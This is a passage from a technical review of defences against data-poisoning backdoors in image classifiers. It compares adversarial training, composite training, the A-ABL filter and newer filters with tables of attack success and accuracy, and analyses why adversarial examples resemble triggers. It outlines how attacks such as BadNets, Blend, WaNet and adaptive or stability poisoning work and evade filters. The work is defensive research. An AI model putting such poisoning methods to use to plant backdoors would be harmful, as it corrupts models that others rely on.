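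The journal version uses a pixel budget of 4/255, a spatial budget of 0.05 and β = 0.8. On CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates between 0.2% and 5%, the attack success rate fell below 10% for all of the six attacks except SIG, whose rate also fell substantially. The weaker result for SIG is unsurprising, since pixel training alone needed a budget of 12/255 to stop it, three times the composite method's pixel budget.

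The preprint tested an earlier version with smaller budgets (2/255 and 0.025) and no random mixing. These are its averages on CIFAR-10 over seven triggers, which did not include SIG:

| Method | Needs clean data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Attack success rate, worst trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Fine-pruning | Yes | 92.2% | 79.0% | 99.9% |
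| Neural attention distillation | Yes | 88.2% | 7.8% | 18.6% |
| Differentially private training | No | 70.7% | 75.5% | 99.9% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | No | 80.5% | 61.2% | 98.8% |
| Composite adversarial training | No | 81.6% | 2.4% | 5.5% |

Fine-pruning and neural attention distillation repair a model after training. Differentially private training limits each sample's influence on the weights and adds noise. Anti-backdoor learning picks out suspicious samples early in training and later makes the network unlearn them. The composite method is the most consistent of the five, but it lowers clean accuracy by 13 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, clean accuracy fell by nearly 20 points, from 75.9% to 56.2%, and one Blend trigger still succeeded 22.9% of the time.

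The comparison probably makes anti-backdoor learning look worse than it is. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the method left a 94.3% attack success rate on checkerboard BadNets. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, ran the same method at a poisoning rate of 10% and measured an attack success rate of 0.4%. The method looks for samples whose loss falls unusually fast, and Zhao and Wressnegger found that poisoned samples stand out in this way at 10% but not at 1%.

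Composite training has the opposite weakness. When Gao and colleagues raised the BadNets poisoning rate to 5% or 10%, composite training still reduced the attack success rate considerably but no longer removed the backdoor. They argue that an attacker can rarely alter so much of a dataset. That may be true, but 10% is a common setting in backdoor research, so results for composite training at 1% are not comparable with most other published figures.

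The preprint also describes an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the adversarial training and optimises faint changes to 1% of the training pictures so that the trained network will respond to a trigger. The attack succeeded up to 48.7% of the time against ordinary training and less than 3% of the time against pixel-based adversarial training at 8/255. This is weak evidence for the defence, because Gao and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the difficulty of the attacker's optimisation problem, and an ordinary visible patch already defeats the same kind of training. Pixel-based training was the only defence they tested against this attack, so the composite method remains untested against an attacker who knows about it.

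*GARD* (2026), a more recent defence for models that learn to match pictures with text, uses a related pairing of a whole-image perturbation and a local one. The local perturbation replaces a square of the picture with a patch tuned to change the model's internal representation as much as possible.

### Robust accuracy, the missing score

Gao and colleagues report clean accuracy and attack success rate but not robust accuracy, so their study evaluates only the backdoor half of the joint defense. A network from composite training should have some resistance to adversarial examples, since the pixel step is a weaker form of PGD training. But its budget is half the usual 8/255, and the published figures don't show how much robustness remains. Robustness after spatial training alone is even less clear, because the network never trains on PGD perturbations of pixel values.

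Zhao and Wressnegger provide the missing results for ordinary pixel-based training. As a baseline for their own method, they adversarially trained a ResNet-18 at 8/255 on versions of CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate, then measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD at the same budget.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 8/255) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 45.3% | – |
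| BadNets | 83.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Trojan patch | 83.6% | 46.5% | 100% |
| Input-aware trigger | 83.8% | 46.7% | 99.8% |
| Blend | 82.8% | 46.2% | 3.4% |
| WaNet | 81.8% | 47.2% | 3.6% |

This independently confirms the division between patches and faint whole-image triggers. Robust accuracy was about the same in networks whose backdoor always worked and in networks where it almost never did. Composite training might combine the low attack success rates with similar robust accuracy, but someone would have to measure it. Composite training would be slower, since each image requires two searches for an adversarial perturbation.

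### Poison without a trigger

Some poisoning has no trigger at all. In a delusive attack, the attacker slightly perturbs correctly labelled training pictures so that the finished network does badly on ordinary ones. Adversarial training has a firmer theoretical basis here than it does against backdoors. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove that if the attacker moves each picture by at most ε, and the defender trains with the same budget, then

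clean loss on the original data ≤ adversarial loss on the poisoned data.

Each original picture lies within ε of its poisoned version. Adversarial training considers the picture with the highest loss in that neighbourhood, so the loss on the original cannot exceed this maximum.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments with a budget of 8/255, six such attacks reduced the clean accuracy of ordinary networks from 94.6% to between 9.4% and 61.4%. Adversarially trained networks kept accuracies between 82.8% and 86.7%. Random noise hardly helped, with accuracies between 10.5% and 63.4%. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' control.

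The theorem doesn't extend to backdoors. It bounds the loss on clean images, which a backdoored network can still classify well. A patch also changes pixels by far more than ε, and dirty-label poisoning changes labels, which the theorem assumes stay fixed.

The guarantee is limited even for delusive attacks. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues challenge the consensus that a defence budget at least as large as the attacker's is enough. Their attack creates "entangled features" that make the poisoned data less useful for training. This is compatible with the theorem, which does not guarantee a low adversarial loss.

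The trainer can also imitate the poisoning attack directly. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, mainly address targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants the network to misclassify one particular picture and leaves that picture unaltered. Their method randomly splits each training batch, using about three quarters of the pictures as poison and the rest as targets. It gives the targets a false label and perturbs the poison pictures so that training on them would push the network towards giving the targets that label. It then trains the network on all the pictures with their original labels. Over 20 trials, this training reduced the success rate of a strong attack from 90% to 0%.

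Geiping and colleagues compared their method with ordinary adversarial training in a setting where the defender retrains only the network's last layer. Adversarial training at 8/255 reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 5%, with a clean accuracy of 77.8%. Their method reduced the success rate to 10%, a difference of one trial in 20, with a clean accuracy of 88.6%. Two filters did better on both measures, with no successful attacks and more than 91% clean accuracy, but the researchers had given the filters the exact number of poisoned pictures.

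Their results on patch backdoors complicate the case against random perturbations. With a small logo on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, the backdoor succeeded 79.7% of the time. Training with pieces of other pictures pasted in at random reduced this to 25.6%, with a clean accuracy of 91.2%. Searching for the worst possible patch took six hours instead of 17 minutes and left the success rate at 79.9%. The search probably returns weak patches because finding the worst one is a hard optimisation problem. Gao and colleagues found that the same cut-and-paste method weakened clean-label BadNets but did far too little against the dirty-label version.

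### Poison that lowers robust accuracy

An attacker can also target the robustness that adversarial training is supposed to provide. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) call this a stability attack in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* The attacker perturbs the training pictures in a seemingly helpful way, so that a separately trained network matches each one more strongly to its correct class.

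The invented cat texture from the previous section shows why this works. It raises certain pixels by 5, which PGD with a budget of 8 can reverse. If the attacker raises the same pixels by another 8 in every training picture of a cat, the texture reaches +13, PGD can only lower it to +5, and the network learns to rely on it. At test time the texture is back at +5, and an ordinary adversarial example with a budget of 8 can reverse it, so that it counts as evidence against the correct class.

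In their experiment, the attacker perturbed the whole CIFAR-10 training set by up to 8/255, and the defender trained with the same budget. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.0% to 35.4%. Clean accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would think the training had gone unusually well.

The remedy is to train with a larger perturbation budget. In the example, a budget of 13 cancels the strengthened texture completely. Tao and colleagues prove that twice the attacker's budget is sufficient in general. An adversarial example lies within ε of a clean picture, which lies within ε of its poisoned version, so training at 2ε covers it. In practice, 14/255 worked best for standard adversarial training and restored robust accuracy to 48.6%, with a clean accuracy of 80.0%. However, a budget raised to protect robust accuracy could leave a patch backdoor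 in place, since Gao and colleagues found the BadNets backdoor at full strength at 12/255.

The attack requires control of most of the data. Robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 50.6% when 80% of the training pictures were clean, the same as with no poison, and fell to 43.7% when only 20% were clean. Tao and colleagues have in mind an organisation that perturbs its own dataset before releasing it, so that competitors cannot easily train a robust model on it.

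## Filtering out the samples that resist attack, then training adversarially

Adversarial training at a budget of 8/255 suppresses faint whole-image triggers such as Blend and WaNet, but patch triggers remain fully effective. Composite adversarial training counters patches by adding a second kind of perturbation. Zhao and Wressnegger instead remove the patched images before adversarial training. Their method, adversarially robust anti-backdoor learning (A-ABL), requires no clean reference images and no knowledge of the trigger. It identifies patched images by their resistance to adversarial attack, because an ordinarily trained network's prediction is harder to change for a patched image than for most clean ones.

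### Why patched pictures resist a weak attack

Suppose a backdoored network has learned to classify any sign with a certain sticker as "speed limit". The defender takes a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" from the training set and perturbs it by at most 2/255 to move the network's prediction away from that label. A change that small hardly dims the sticker, so the prediction stays the same. But it is often enough to change the prediction for a clean speed-limit sign, which an ordinary network recognises partly by faint textures. Images poisoned by the Blend attack are about as fragile as clean ones because their trigger, an overlaid cartoon, is also faint.

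Zhao and Wressnegger observed this difference in ResNet-18 networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10. The attack left the labels of most pictures with a BadNets or Trojan patch unchanged, even with extra attack steps, but changed the labels of pictures with a Blend or WaNet trigger. They therefore filter by adversarial vulnerability, meaning how easily a small perturbation changes the network's prediction.

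The attack also helps identify poisoned pictures when they are rare. At a poisoning rate of 1%, ordinary training loss no longer distinguishes BadNets pictures from clean ones, but loss under the 2/255 attack does, because it rises sharply on clean pictures and stays low on patched ones.

Random distortions separate the two groups much less well than the attack does. When Zhao and Wressnegger replaced the attack with three automatic data-augmentation methods, the filter kept only 10% to 22% of the BadNets version of CIFAR-10, and 6.2% to 9.3% of what it kept was poisoned. With the attack, it kept 82% of the data, of which 0.13% was poisoned.

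### The algorithm

A-ABL has five steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the data for 20 epochs, or passes through the dataset.
2. Attack every training picture once, with a budget of 2/255 and five steps. The attack works like PGD but starts from the picture itself instead of a random point nearby. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger pictures, the budget is 1/255.
3. Score each attacked picture by how far the network has moved away from the picture's label.
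4. Find a threshold that divides the scores into two groups, and discard the pictures in the low group, which resisted the attack.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining pictures for 100 epochs, using adversarial training with ten-step PGD and a budget of 8/255.

The filter adds little computation. The first two steps take 20 training passes and five attack passes per picture, compared with about 1,100 passes in the last step. Since the filter shrinks the dataset, the whole procedure can take less computation than adversarial training on all the data.

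The score is the symmetric cross-entropy. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the picture's label after the attack. Then

score = α · (−ln p) + β · C · (1 − p).

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The second, called reverse cross-entropy, cannot exceed β · C. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025), Zhao and Wressnegger give the usual weights for CIFAR-10 as α = 0.1 and β = 1. They define C as −ln ε and state that ε = 10⁻⁵, but the value they report for C/2, 4.6052, fits ε = 10⁻⁴. The example below uses 10⁻⁴, so C = 9.21.

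Take five invented training pictures, all labelled "speed limit":

| Picture | p after the attack | Cross-entropy alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickered stop sign 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Stickered stop sign 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Clean speed-limit sign 1 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 6.57 |
| Clean speed-limit sign 2 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 9.05 |
| Clean speed-limit sign 3 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.89 |

Otsu's method, which comes from image processing, tries every threshold and picks the one that maximises w₀ · w₁ · (μ₁ − μ₀)². Here w₀ and w₁ are the shares of pictures below and above the threshold, and μ₀ and μ₁ are their average scores. A threshold between 0.47 and 6.57 gives 0.4 × 0.6 × (8.50 − 0.28)² ≈ 16.2. The other three splits give 6.6, 12.1 and 5.5. The method therefore discards the two stickered signs and keeps the three clean ones.

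With cross-entropy alone, the same calculation would put the threshold between 3.00 and 6.91 and also discard two clean signs, because a single badly misclassified picture widens the range of losses. The bounded second term brings the losses of the misclassified pictures closer together. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) drop the cross-entropy term and split at C/2, which would divide these five pictures the same way.

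The threshold adapts to the data, so the defender doesn't need to guess the poisoning rate. However, the filter kept exactly 90.00% of CIFAR-10 with no poison, with Blend, and with SSBA, an attack that hides a different faint pattern in each picture. Otsu's method is unlikely to produce the same figure three times by chance, so the program probably always removes at least 10% of the data, a rule that Zhao and Wressnegger do not describe.

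### What each stage leaves behind

The main CIFAR-10 experiments used seven attacks. Six poisoned 10% of the dataset, and the label-consistent attack, which is a clean-label attack, altered half of the target class, or 5% of the dataset. The last three columns show the attack success rates for the filter alone, adversarial training alone and the full method.

| Trigger | Data kept by the filter | Poisoning rate after the filter | Filter, then ordinary training | Adversarial training, no filter | A-ABL |
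|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 82.3% | 0.13% | 4.5% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Trojan patch | 77.0% | 0.06% | 1.6% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Label-consistent | 84.8% | 0.00% | 0.6% | 99.97% | 0.6% |
| Input-aware | 82.8% | 0.32% | 99.93% | 99.8% | 6.9% |
| Blend | 90.0% | 10.04% | 99.95% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| SSBA | 90.0% | 10.49% | 100% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| WaNet | 86.3% | 11.52% | 98.6% | 3.6% | 3.3% |

On BadNets, the filter discarded about 8,800 of the 50,000 pictures. Roughly 4,950 were poisoned and 3,900 were clean, so the filter removed nearly all the poison, but also about 9% of the clean data. On Blend, it discarded 5,000 pictures, of which about 480 were poisoned, slightly fewer than random removal would have eliminated. On WaNet, the filter raised the poisoning rate because it removed thousands of clean pictures and almost no warped ones.

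For six of the triggers, one stage provides nearly all the protection. Only the input-aware trigger requires both. The filter left about 130 poisoned pictures out of 5,000, enough for ordinary training to produce a backdoor that almost always worked. Adversarial training on the same pictures cut the attack's success rate to 6.88%, still the highest for A-ABL in this experiment.

Zhao and Wressnegger attribute this to the small number of poisoned pictures that remain. In a separate test, they found that adversarial training also suppresses patch backdoors when the poisoning rate is very low. That rate must be well below those in the earlier studies, since Gao and colleagues' clean-label BadNets backdoor survived adversarial training at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Another possible explanation is that the remaining pictures have weaker triggers. These triggers failed to withstand a perturbation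 of 2/255, so a perturbation of 8/255 should disrupt them more easily than it would the triggers in typical poisoned pictures. Training on 130 randomly chosen poisoned pictures would distinguish between the two explanations.

The results carry over to VGG16, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. Attack success after A-ABL never exceeded 7.8%, and on each network the input-aware trigger again had the highest remaining success rate or came within 0.2 percentage points of it.

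### Where the lost accuracy goes

Averaged over the seven attacks on CIFAR-10, A-ABL has a clean accuracy of 82.90%, a robust accuracy of 47.15% and an attack success rate of 3.00%. Adversarial training on the unfiltered data gives 83.42%, 46.65% and 59.19%. Zhao and Wressnegger also ran four defences that address only backdoors. The most accurate of these, D-ST, has a clean accuracy of 91.43% and an attack success rate of 25.42%.

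A-ABL's clean accuracy is 8.53 percentage points lower than D-ST's. Adversarial training without a filter has clean accuracy 8.01 points lower than D-ST's, so the filter accounts for the remaining 0.52 points, or about 6% of the difference.

The experiments with ordinary training support the same conclusion. On six of the seven attacks, ordinary training on the filtered data averages 93.5% clean accuracy, compared with the 93.7% that Zhao and Wressnegger later reported for undefended networks of the same kind, so filtering lowers clean accuracy by about 0.2 points. Over all seven attacks, switching from ordinary to adversarial training on the filtered data lowers it from 93.6% to 82.9%.

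The balance is similar on the other two datasets, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 8/255) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Filter, then ordinary training | 93.6% | – | 57.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, no filter | 83.4% | 46.7% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | A-ABL | 82.9% | 47.2% | 3.0% |
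| GTSRB | Filter, then ordinary training | 96.1% | – | 42.2% |
| GTSRB | Adversarial training, no filter | 89.2% | 61.7% | 55.4% |
| GTSRB | A-ABL | 88.0% | 60.0% | 1.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Filter, then ordinary training | 57.5% | – | 43.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial training, no filter | 41.7% | 20.9% | 58.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | A-ABL | 41.7% | 21.1% | 1.8% |

The filter reduces accuracy most on traffic signs, where clean accuracy falls by 1.2 points and robust accuracy by 1.7. Many clean signs are so easy to recognise that they also resist the 2/255 attack. On unpoisoned GTSRB data, the filter discarded just over half of the images. Clean accuracy after adversarial training fell only from 89.3% to 87.4%, probably because the discarded signs were easy ones that the network did not need.

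Tiny-ImageNet is the opposite extreme. The filter does no measurable harm, but adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by almost 16 points, and the trained network still misclassifies nearly four out of five images under attack. A-ABL removes the backdoor on this dataset but does not make the network usefully robust.

### Triggers and data that strain the method

The two stages complement each other only if every trigger is either strong enough for the filter to detect or weak enough for adversarial training to suppress. A whole-image trigger of medium strength might escape both. Zhao and Wressnegger tested Blend at an opacity of 0.1, but Gao and colleagues found that at 0.2, adversarial training at 8/255 no longer eliminated the backdoor. Doubling the opacity doubles the amount the cartoon adds to each pixel, for example from 8 to 16. Nobody has tested whether this makes the images resistant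 enough for the filter to catch.

A-ABL is probably also weak against a plain clean-label patch. Weng and colleagues' ImageNet patch hardly worked until they trained the network adversarially. A-ABL's filter relies on an ordinarily trained network, which would barely have learned such a backdoor and might not respond to the patch. The A-ABL experiments include only one clean-label attack, the label-consistent one, which adds noise that makes even an ordinarily trained network learn the trigger.

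Zhao and Wressnegger did measure one failure, which occurred under heavy WaNet poisoning. They varied the poisoning rate for six of the attacks. At 1% and 5%, attack success stayed below 6% and clean accuracy above 82%. At 20%, the other five attacks still succeeded less than 8% of the time, but WaNet succeeded 14.28% of the time, and clean accuracy was 72.17% and robust accuracy 37.19%. WaNet also adds two correctly labelled, randomly warped pictures for every poisoned one, so the attacker had altered 60% of the dataset. Few attackers could alter that much data, but the result shows that the method can lose clean accuracy, robust accuracy and backdoor resistance at once.

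A filter can also fail by keeping too little. D-ST sorts training pictures into clean, suspicious and poisoned sets according to how sensitive they are to transformations. On its own, it left Blend with an attack success rate of 55.5% on CIFAR-10 and WaNet with 99.7%. Zhao and Wressnegger then applied adversarial training to D-ST's sets:

| Dataset and trigger | Set used for adversarial training | Share of data | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
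|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blend | Clean only | 32.4% | 0.44% | 45.7% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | Clean and suspicious | 95.6% | 7.81% | 82.4% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | Clean only | 91.9% | 8.47% | 80.0% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | Clean and suspicious | 94.9% | 9.04% | 81.1% | 3.7% |
| GTSRB, Blend | Clean only | 20.0% | 1.95% | 67.5% | 1.5% |
| GTSRB, Blend | Clean and suspicious | 95.0% | 5.47% | 88.3% | 3.6% |
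| GTSRB, WaNet | Clean only | 19.9% | 10.00% | 62.5% | 7.2% |
| GTSRB, WaNet | Clean and suspicious | 95.0% | 10.05% | 87.9% | 2.7% |

For these triggers, it is better to keep almost all the samples and rely on adversarial training to counter the poison. The much cleaner CIFAR-10 set even has the higher attack success rate for Blend. Ordinary mistakes probably explain part of that. A network that misclassifies 54% of pictures, with its errors spread evenly over nine wrong classes, would assign about 6% of pictures from other classes to the target class without any backdoor. Similarly, A-ABL's 1.3% attack success rate on BadNets is indistinguishable from no backdoor, since a network with 83.6% clean accuracy would reach about 1.8% through mistakes alone.

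A theoretical result supports filtering only as much as the training requires. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) shows that a classifier robust to backdoor perturbations is statistically attainable exactly when an algorithm can filter out enough outliers for direct minimisation of the robust loss to generalise. For a faint Blend trigger, no filtering seems to be needed. The theorem does not guarantee that A-ABL works, because it concerns robustness to the trigger's own changes, and a visible patch is far outside the 8/255 budget.

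### How firm the figures are

Zhao and Wressnegger measured robust accuracy only with ten-step PGD, the same attack they trained against. A stronger attack would probably lower A-ABL's 47.15% by a few points. In Tao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, robust accuracy was 3.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. The comparison with plain adversarial training should be less sensitive to the choice of attack, because both networks were tested with the same one.

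They also report no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about A-ABL could tune a trigger until poisoned pictures were just fragile enough to pass the filter, then check whether the backdoor survived adversarial training. The input-aware result suggests that this tuning is feasible for at least some pictures.

The A-ABL paper gives one figure for each setting, without a spread over repeated runs, so small differences, such as the apparent half-point gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, mean little. Figures for rival defences can also vary widely between papers. DBD, which first trains the network without labels and then splits the data in half, left the label-consistent attack with a success rate of 1.47% in the A-ABL paper and 100% in Zhao and Wressnegger's HARVEY paper a few months later, although both used the same dataset, network and share of the target class poisoned. Such variation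 is unlikely to explain A-ABL's advantage over plain adversarial training on patch triggers, because the attack success rate falls from about 100% to below 2% on all three datasets.

### Newer filters without adversarial training

Defences from 2025 and 2026 that address only backdoors lose almost no clean accuracy. HARVEY, the method in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, deliberately trains a strongly backdoored network. In each round, it trains this network on the most suspicious pictures and makes it unlearn the rest, until a low loss reliably indicates that a picture is poisoned. It then removes the pictures it identifies as poisoned and trains a new network on the others. Unlike A-ABL's filter, it removes the poison in Blend and WaNet attacks as well as in patch attacks.

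In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), Zhao and Wressnegger showed that HARVEY is vulnerable to an adaptive version of Blend, which puts only pieces of a stronger cartoon on the poisoned pictures and succeeded 75.4% of the time. A-ABL's filter also misses triggers like Blend. Zhao and Wressnegger's replacement for HARVEY, ABCS, keeps the roughly 55% of pictures about which the network stays most uncertain over many epochs, and it reduced the attack's success rate to 5.7%. They also considered choosing the pictures nearest to the network's decision boundary, a criterion close to adversarial vulnerability, but rejected it and two others because such criteria gave unstable results, let poison through or lowered accuracy.

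A defender with 30 trusted pictures per class can use a more precise filter. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs each picture's internal features as a mixture of those of trusted pictures with the same label, then looks for a shift that many of the reconstruction errors share. On CIFAR-10, the filter caught 99.7% of the poisoned pictures on average and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the clean ones. On unpoisoned datasets, it removed nothing, whereas A-ABL discards a tenth of CIFAR-10 and half of the traffic signs. SCR assumes that the attacker has only one target class.

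*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids filtering by adding a shallow side branch to the network, training the branch to absorb the backdoor, and then removing it.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Network | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ABL, same six attacks as HARVEY | ResNet-18 | 10%* | 93.7% | 82.9% | 2.7% |
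| HARVEY | ResNet-18 | 10%* | 93.7% | 93.6% | 0.9% |
| ABCS | ResNet-18 | 5% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 1.8% |
| SCR, then ordinary training | ResNet-18 | 1–5% | 95.0% (clean data) | 94.6% | 0.5% |
| Decoy branch | WRN-16-1, a smaller network | 10% | 89.8% | 89.4% | About 1% or less |

*5% for the label-consistent attack.

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, and the gap in clean accuracy is nearly 11 points. The corresponding gap is about 9 points on GTSRB and 15 on Tiny-ImageNet. These newer studies report clean accuracy and attack success but not robust accuracy. Their final networks never train on adversarial examples, so their robust accuracy is probably close to the zero that Weng and colleagues measured for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

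An obvious next step is to run one of the newer filters before adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, even a perfect filter could add less than a point to A-ABL's clean accuracy of 82.9%, because adversarial training on the complete, unpoisoned dataset reached only 83.5% in Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments. The benefit would have to come from catching triggers that A-ABL may miss, such as stronger versions of Blend, and from keeping more of the clean data on easy datasets such as GTSRB.

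## Why adversarial examples of a backdoored model resemble triggered inputs

A-ABL's filter works because a small perturbation seldom moves a patched picture out of the target class. When an attack changes the same network's prediction for a clean picture, the new prediction is the target class far more often than chance would produce, even if the attack is untargeted.

### Where an untargeted attack lands

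An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct label without aiming for a particular wrong class. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense*, Mu, Wang and Niu (2022) ran this attack on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. About 10% of the predictions fell in each class on a clean network, while about 40% fell in the backdoor's target class on a network with a WaNet backdoor. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported a share above 40% in their main example and found the same pattern with other backdoors, datasets and attack algorithms.

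The target's share is often below 40%. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2023) made each of ten classes the target in turn. The target's share ranged from 29% to 51% for WaNet on ten ImageNet classes, and from 25% to 32% for Blend on CIFAR-10 with a picture of a dog as the trigger.

In the Blend results, class 1 received 4% to 5% of the predictions for adversarial examples when another class was the target and 25% when it was the target. For class 3, the share rose from between 10% and 12% to 32%. The backdoor therefore added about 20 percentage points in both cases, although class 3's share was higher to begin with. However, Mu and colleagues set the perturbation's parameters separately for each backdoor, which a defender who doesn't know the backdoor could not do.

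Niu and colleagues then compared the pictures' features, meaning the output of the network's last convolutional layer. They measured how far the backdoored network's adversarial examples were from triggered pictures and from a clean network's adversarial examples.

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10: distance to triggered pictures | CIFAR-10: distance to clean network's adversarial examples | GTSRB: distance to triggered pictures | GTSRB: distance to clean network's adversarial examples |
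|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.97 | 2.09 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| SIG | 0.93 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| Blend | 0.82 | 1.60 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| Input-aware | 0.75 | 1.64 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| WaNet | 0.90 | 2.64 | 1.10 | 1.84 |

The adversarial examples are closer to the triggered pictures in every row, though on traffic signs the gap is small for BadNets and the input-aware trigger. An earlier comparison by Mu and colleagues used a fairer baseline, measuring both kinds of adversarial example against the same triggered pictures. For WaNet, the distance was 48.1 for the clean network's examples and 15.9 for the backdoored network's. (The scale of the features differs between the two papers.)

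Niu and colleagues suggest that the trigger and the perturbation activate the same "backdoor neurons". The distances don't establish this, because any picture that a network assigns to a class is likely to have features near that class. In their plot, adversarial examples, triggered pictures and ordinary pictures of the target class all lie close together. A better test would be to switch off the neurons that respond to the trigger and see whether adversarial examples still tend to be classified as the target class.

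### The theorem for a linear classifier

Mu, Niu and colleagues prove a version of the link for a linear classifier, which gives class j a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. They make these assumptions:

- The clean pictures, scaled to length 1, vary in only some of the possible directions in pixel space, and the trigger P is perpendicular to all of them.
- The attacker adds P to ℓ training pictures from the target class and leaves the labels alone.
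- Without the backdoor, the correct class leads every other class by at least τ.
- This lead is large compared with the backdoor's effect on the weights, and the perturbation is small.
- One perturbation r, shared by all pictures from other classes, has to push them towards the target class.

Only training images in the target class contain the trigger P, so training gives that class's weights a positive component along P and the other classes' weights a zero or negative one. The best adversarial perturbation r points along the average difference between the target class's weights and those of the other classes. This difference has a component along P, so r does too.

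Let r_P be the part of r that lies along the trigger, K the number of classes, and a = ℓ|P|². In the form that Niu and colleagues give, the theorem states

|r_P| / |r| ≥ (√2 − 1)a / √[ (√2 − 1)²a² + (a + c)² ], where c = √2·K / (exp(τ) + K).

With ten classes, a lead of τ = 1 and a = 1, c is 1.11 and the bound is 0.414 / √(0.17 + 4.46) ≈ 0.19. Using 2K, as in the 2023 proof by Mu and colleagues, instead of the later version's √2·K lowers the bound to 0.16.

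The theorem guarantees much less than Niu and colleagues' conclusion that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger. The bound stays below 0.38 however large a becomes, and even a bound of 0.38 would allow an angle of up to 67.5 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger. With a bound of 0.19, the angle could be 79 degrees. Both values are still well above the ratio of about 0.02 that a random direction among CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values would typically give.

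The proof also has a gap, because its upper bound on the training loss assumes that the loss on triggered pictures falls linearly with the weight on the trigger. The real loss flattens out as it approaches zero, so a strong trigger needs little weight. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a more exact analysis of linear models, finds that the classifier's alignment with the trigger rises to a peak as the trigger gets stronger and then falls. The alignment is greater when the trigger lies in a direction in which the data vary little, so a perpendicular trigger is a favourable case for the theorem. The qualitative conclusion still holds, because training will put some weight on a pattern that appears only in the target class.

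### Easy to reach and hard to leave

The theorem concerns a single perturbation aimed at the target class, but the experiments computed a separate, untargeted perturbation for each picture, so the theorem alone doesn't explain the original observation. A small invented example covers the untargeted case and also explains why patched pictures resist attack.

Suppose a linear classifier scores "dog" 1 point above every other class for a picture of a dog. Moving the picture one unit in the best direction closes the gap to any one of those classes by 1 point, so an attacker has to move it a distance of 1.

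Now suppose the classifier has a backdoor whose target is "cat", and each unit of the trigger adds 1 point to the cat score. The trigger is perpendicular to the direction the attacker was already using, so moving diagonally closes the gap to "cat" by √2 points per unit. The attacker reaches "cat" after about 0.71 units, while every other class is still 1 unit away, so an untargeted attack that takes the shortest route ends in the target class.

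Adding the whole trigger, which has a length of 3 units, to the dog image raises the cat score by 3 points, from 1 point behind the dog score to 2 points ahead. The shortest distance back to the decision boundary is now 2/√2, or about 1.41 units, twice the distance from the clean image. An attack with a budget of 1 unit can therefore change the prediction for the clean image but not for the triggered one.

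If the trigger is only 1.5 units long, the cat score leads by half a point, and a move of 0.35 units removes that lead. This would explain why the A-ABL filter misses pictures with a faint Blend trigger. The target class is easy to reach in all of these cases, but hard to leave only when the trigger moves the picture well past the boundary.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observed the same difference in deep networks in *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* An adversarial example lies just past the decision boundary because the attacker wants the smallest change that works. A fixed trigger has to move every image across the boundary, including those hardest to move, so it moves most images much further than necessary.

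### How much of this holds in deep networks

A backdoor can be nearly linear even though the deep network containing it is not. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets poisoning. After ten epochs, the attack success rate was already 100%, while clean accuracy was only 71%. At the end of training, clean accuracy was 94%, and the relationship between triggered inputs and the network's output had a linearity score of 0.99. The weight changes for the backdoor and for the ordinary task were close to perpendicular, at an angle of 79 degrees.

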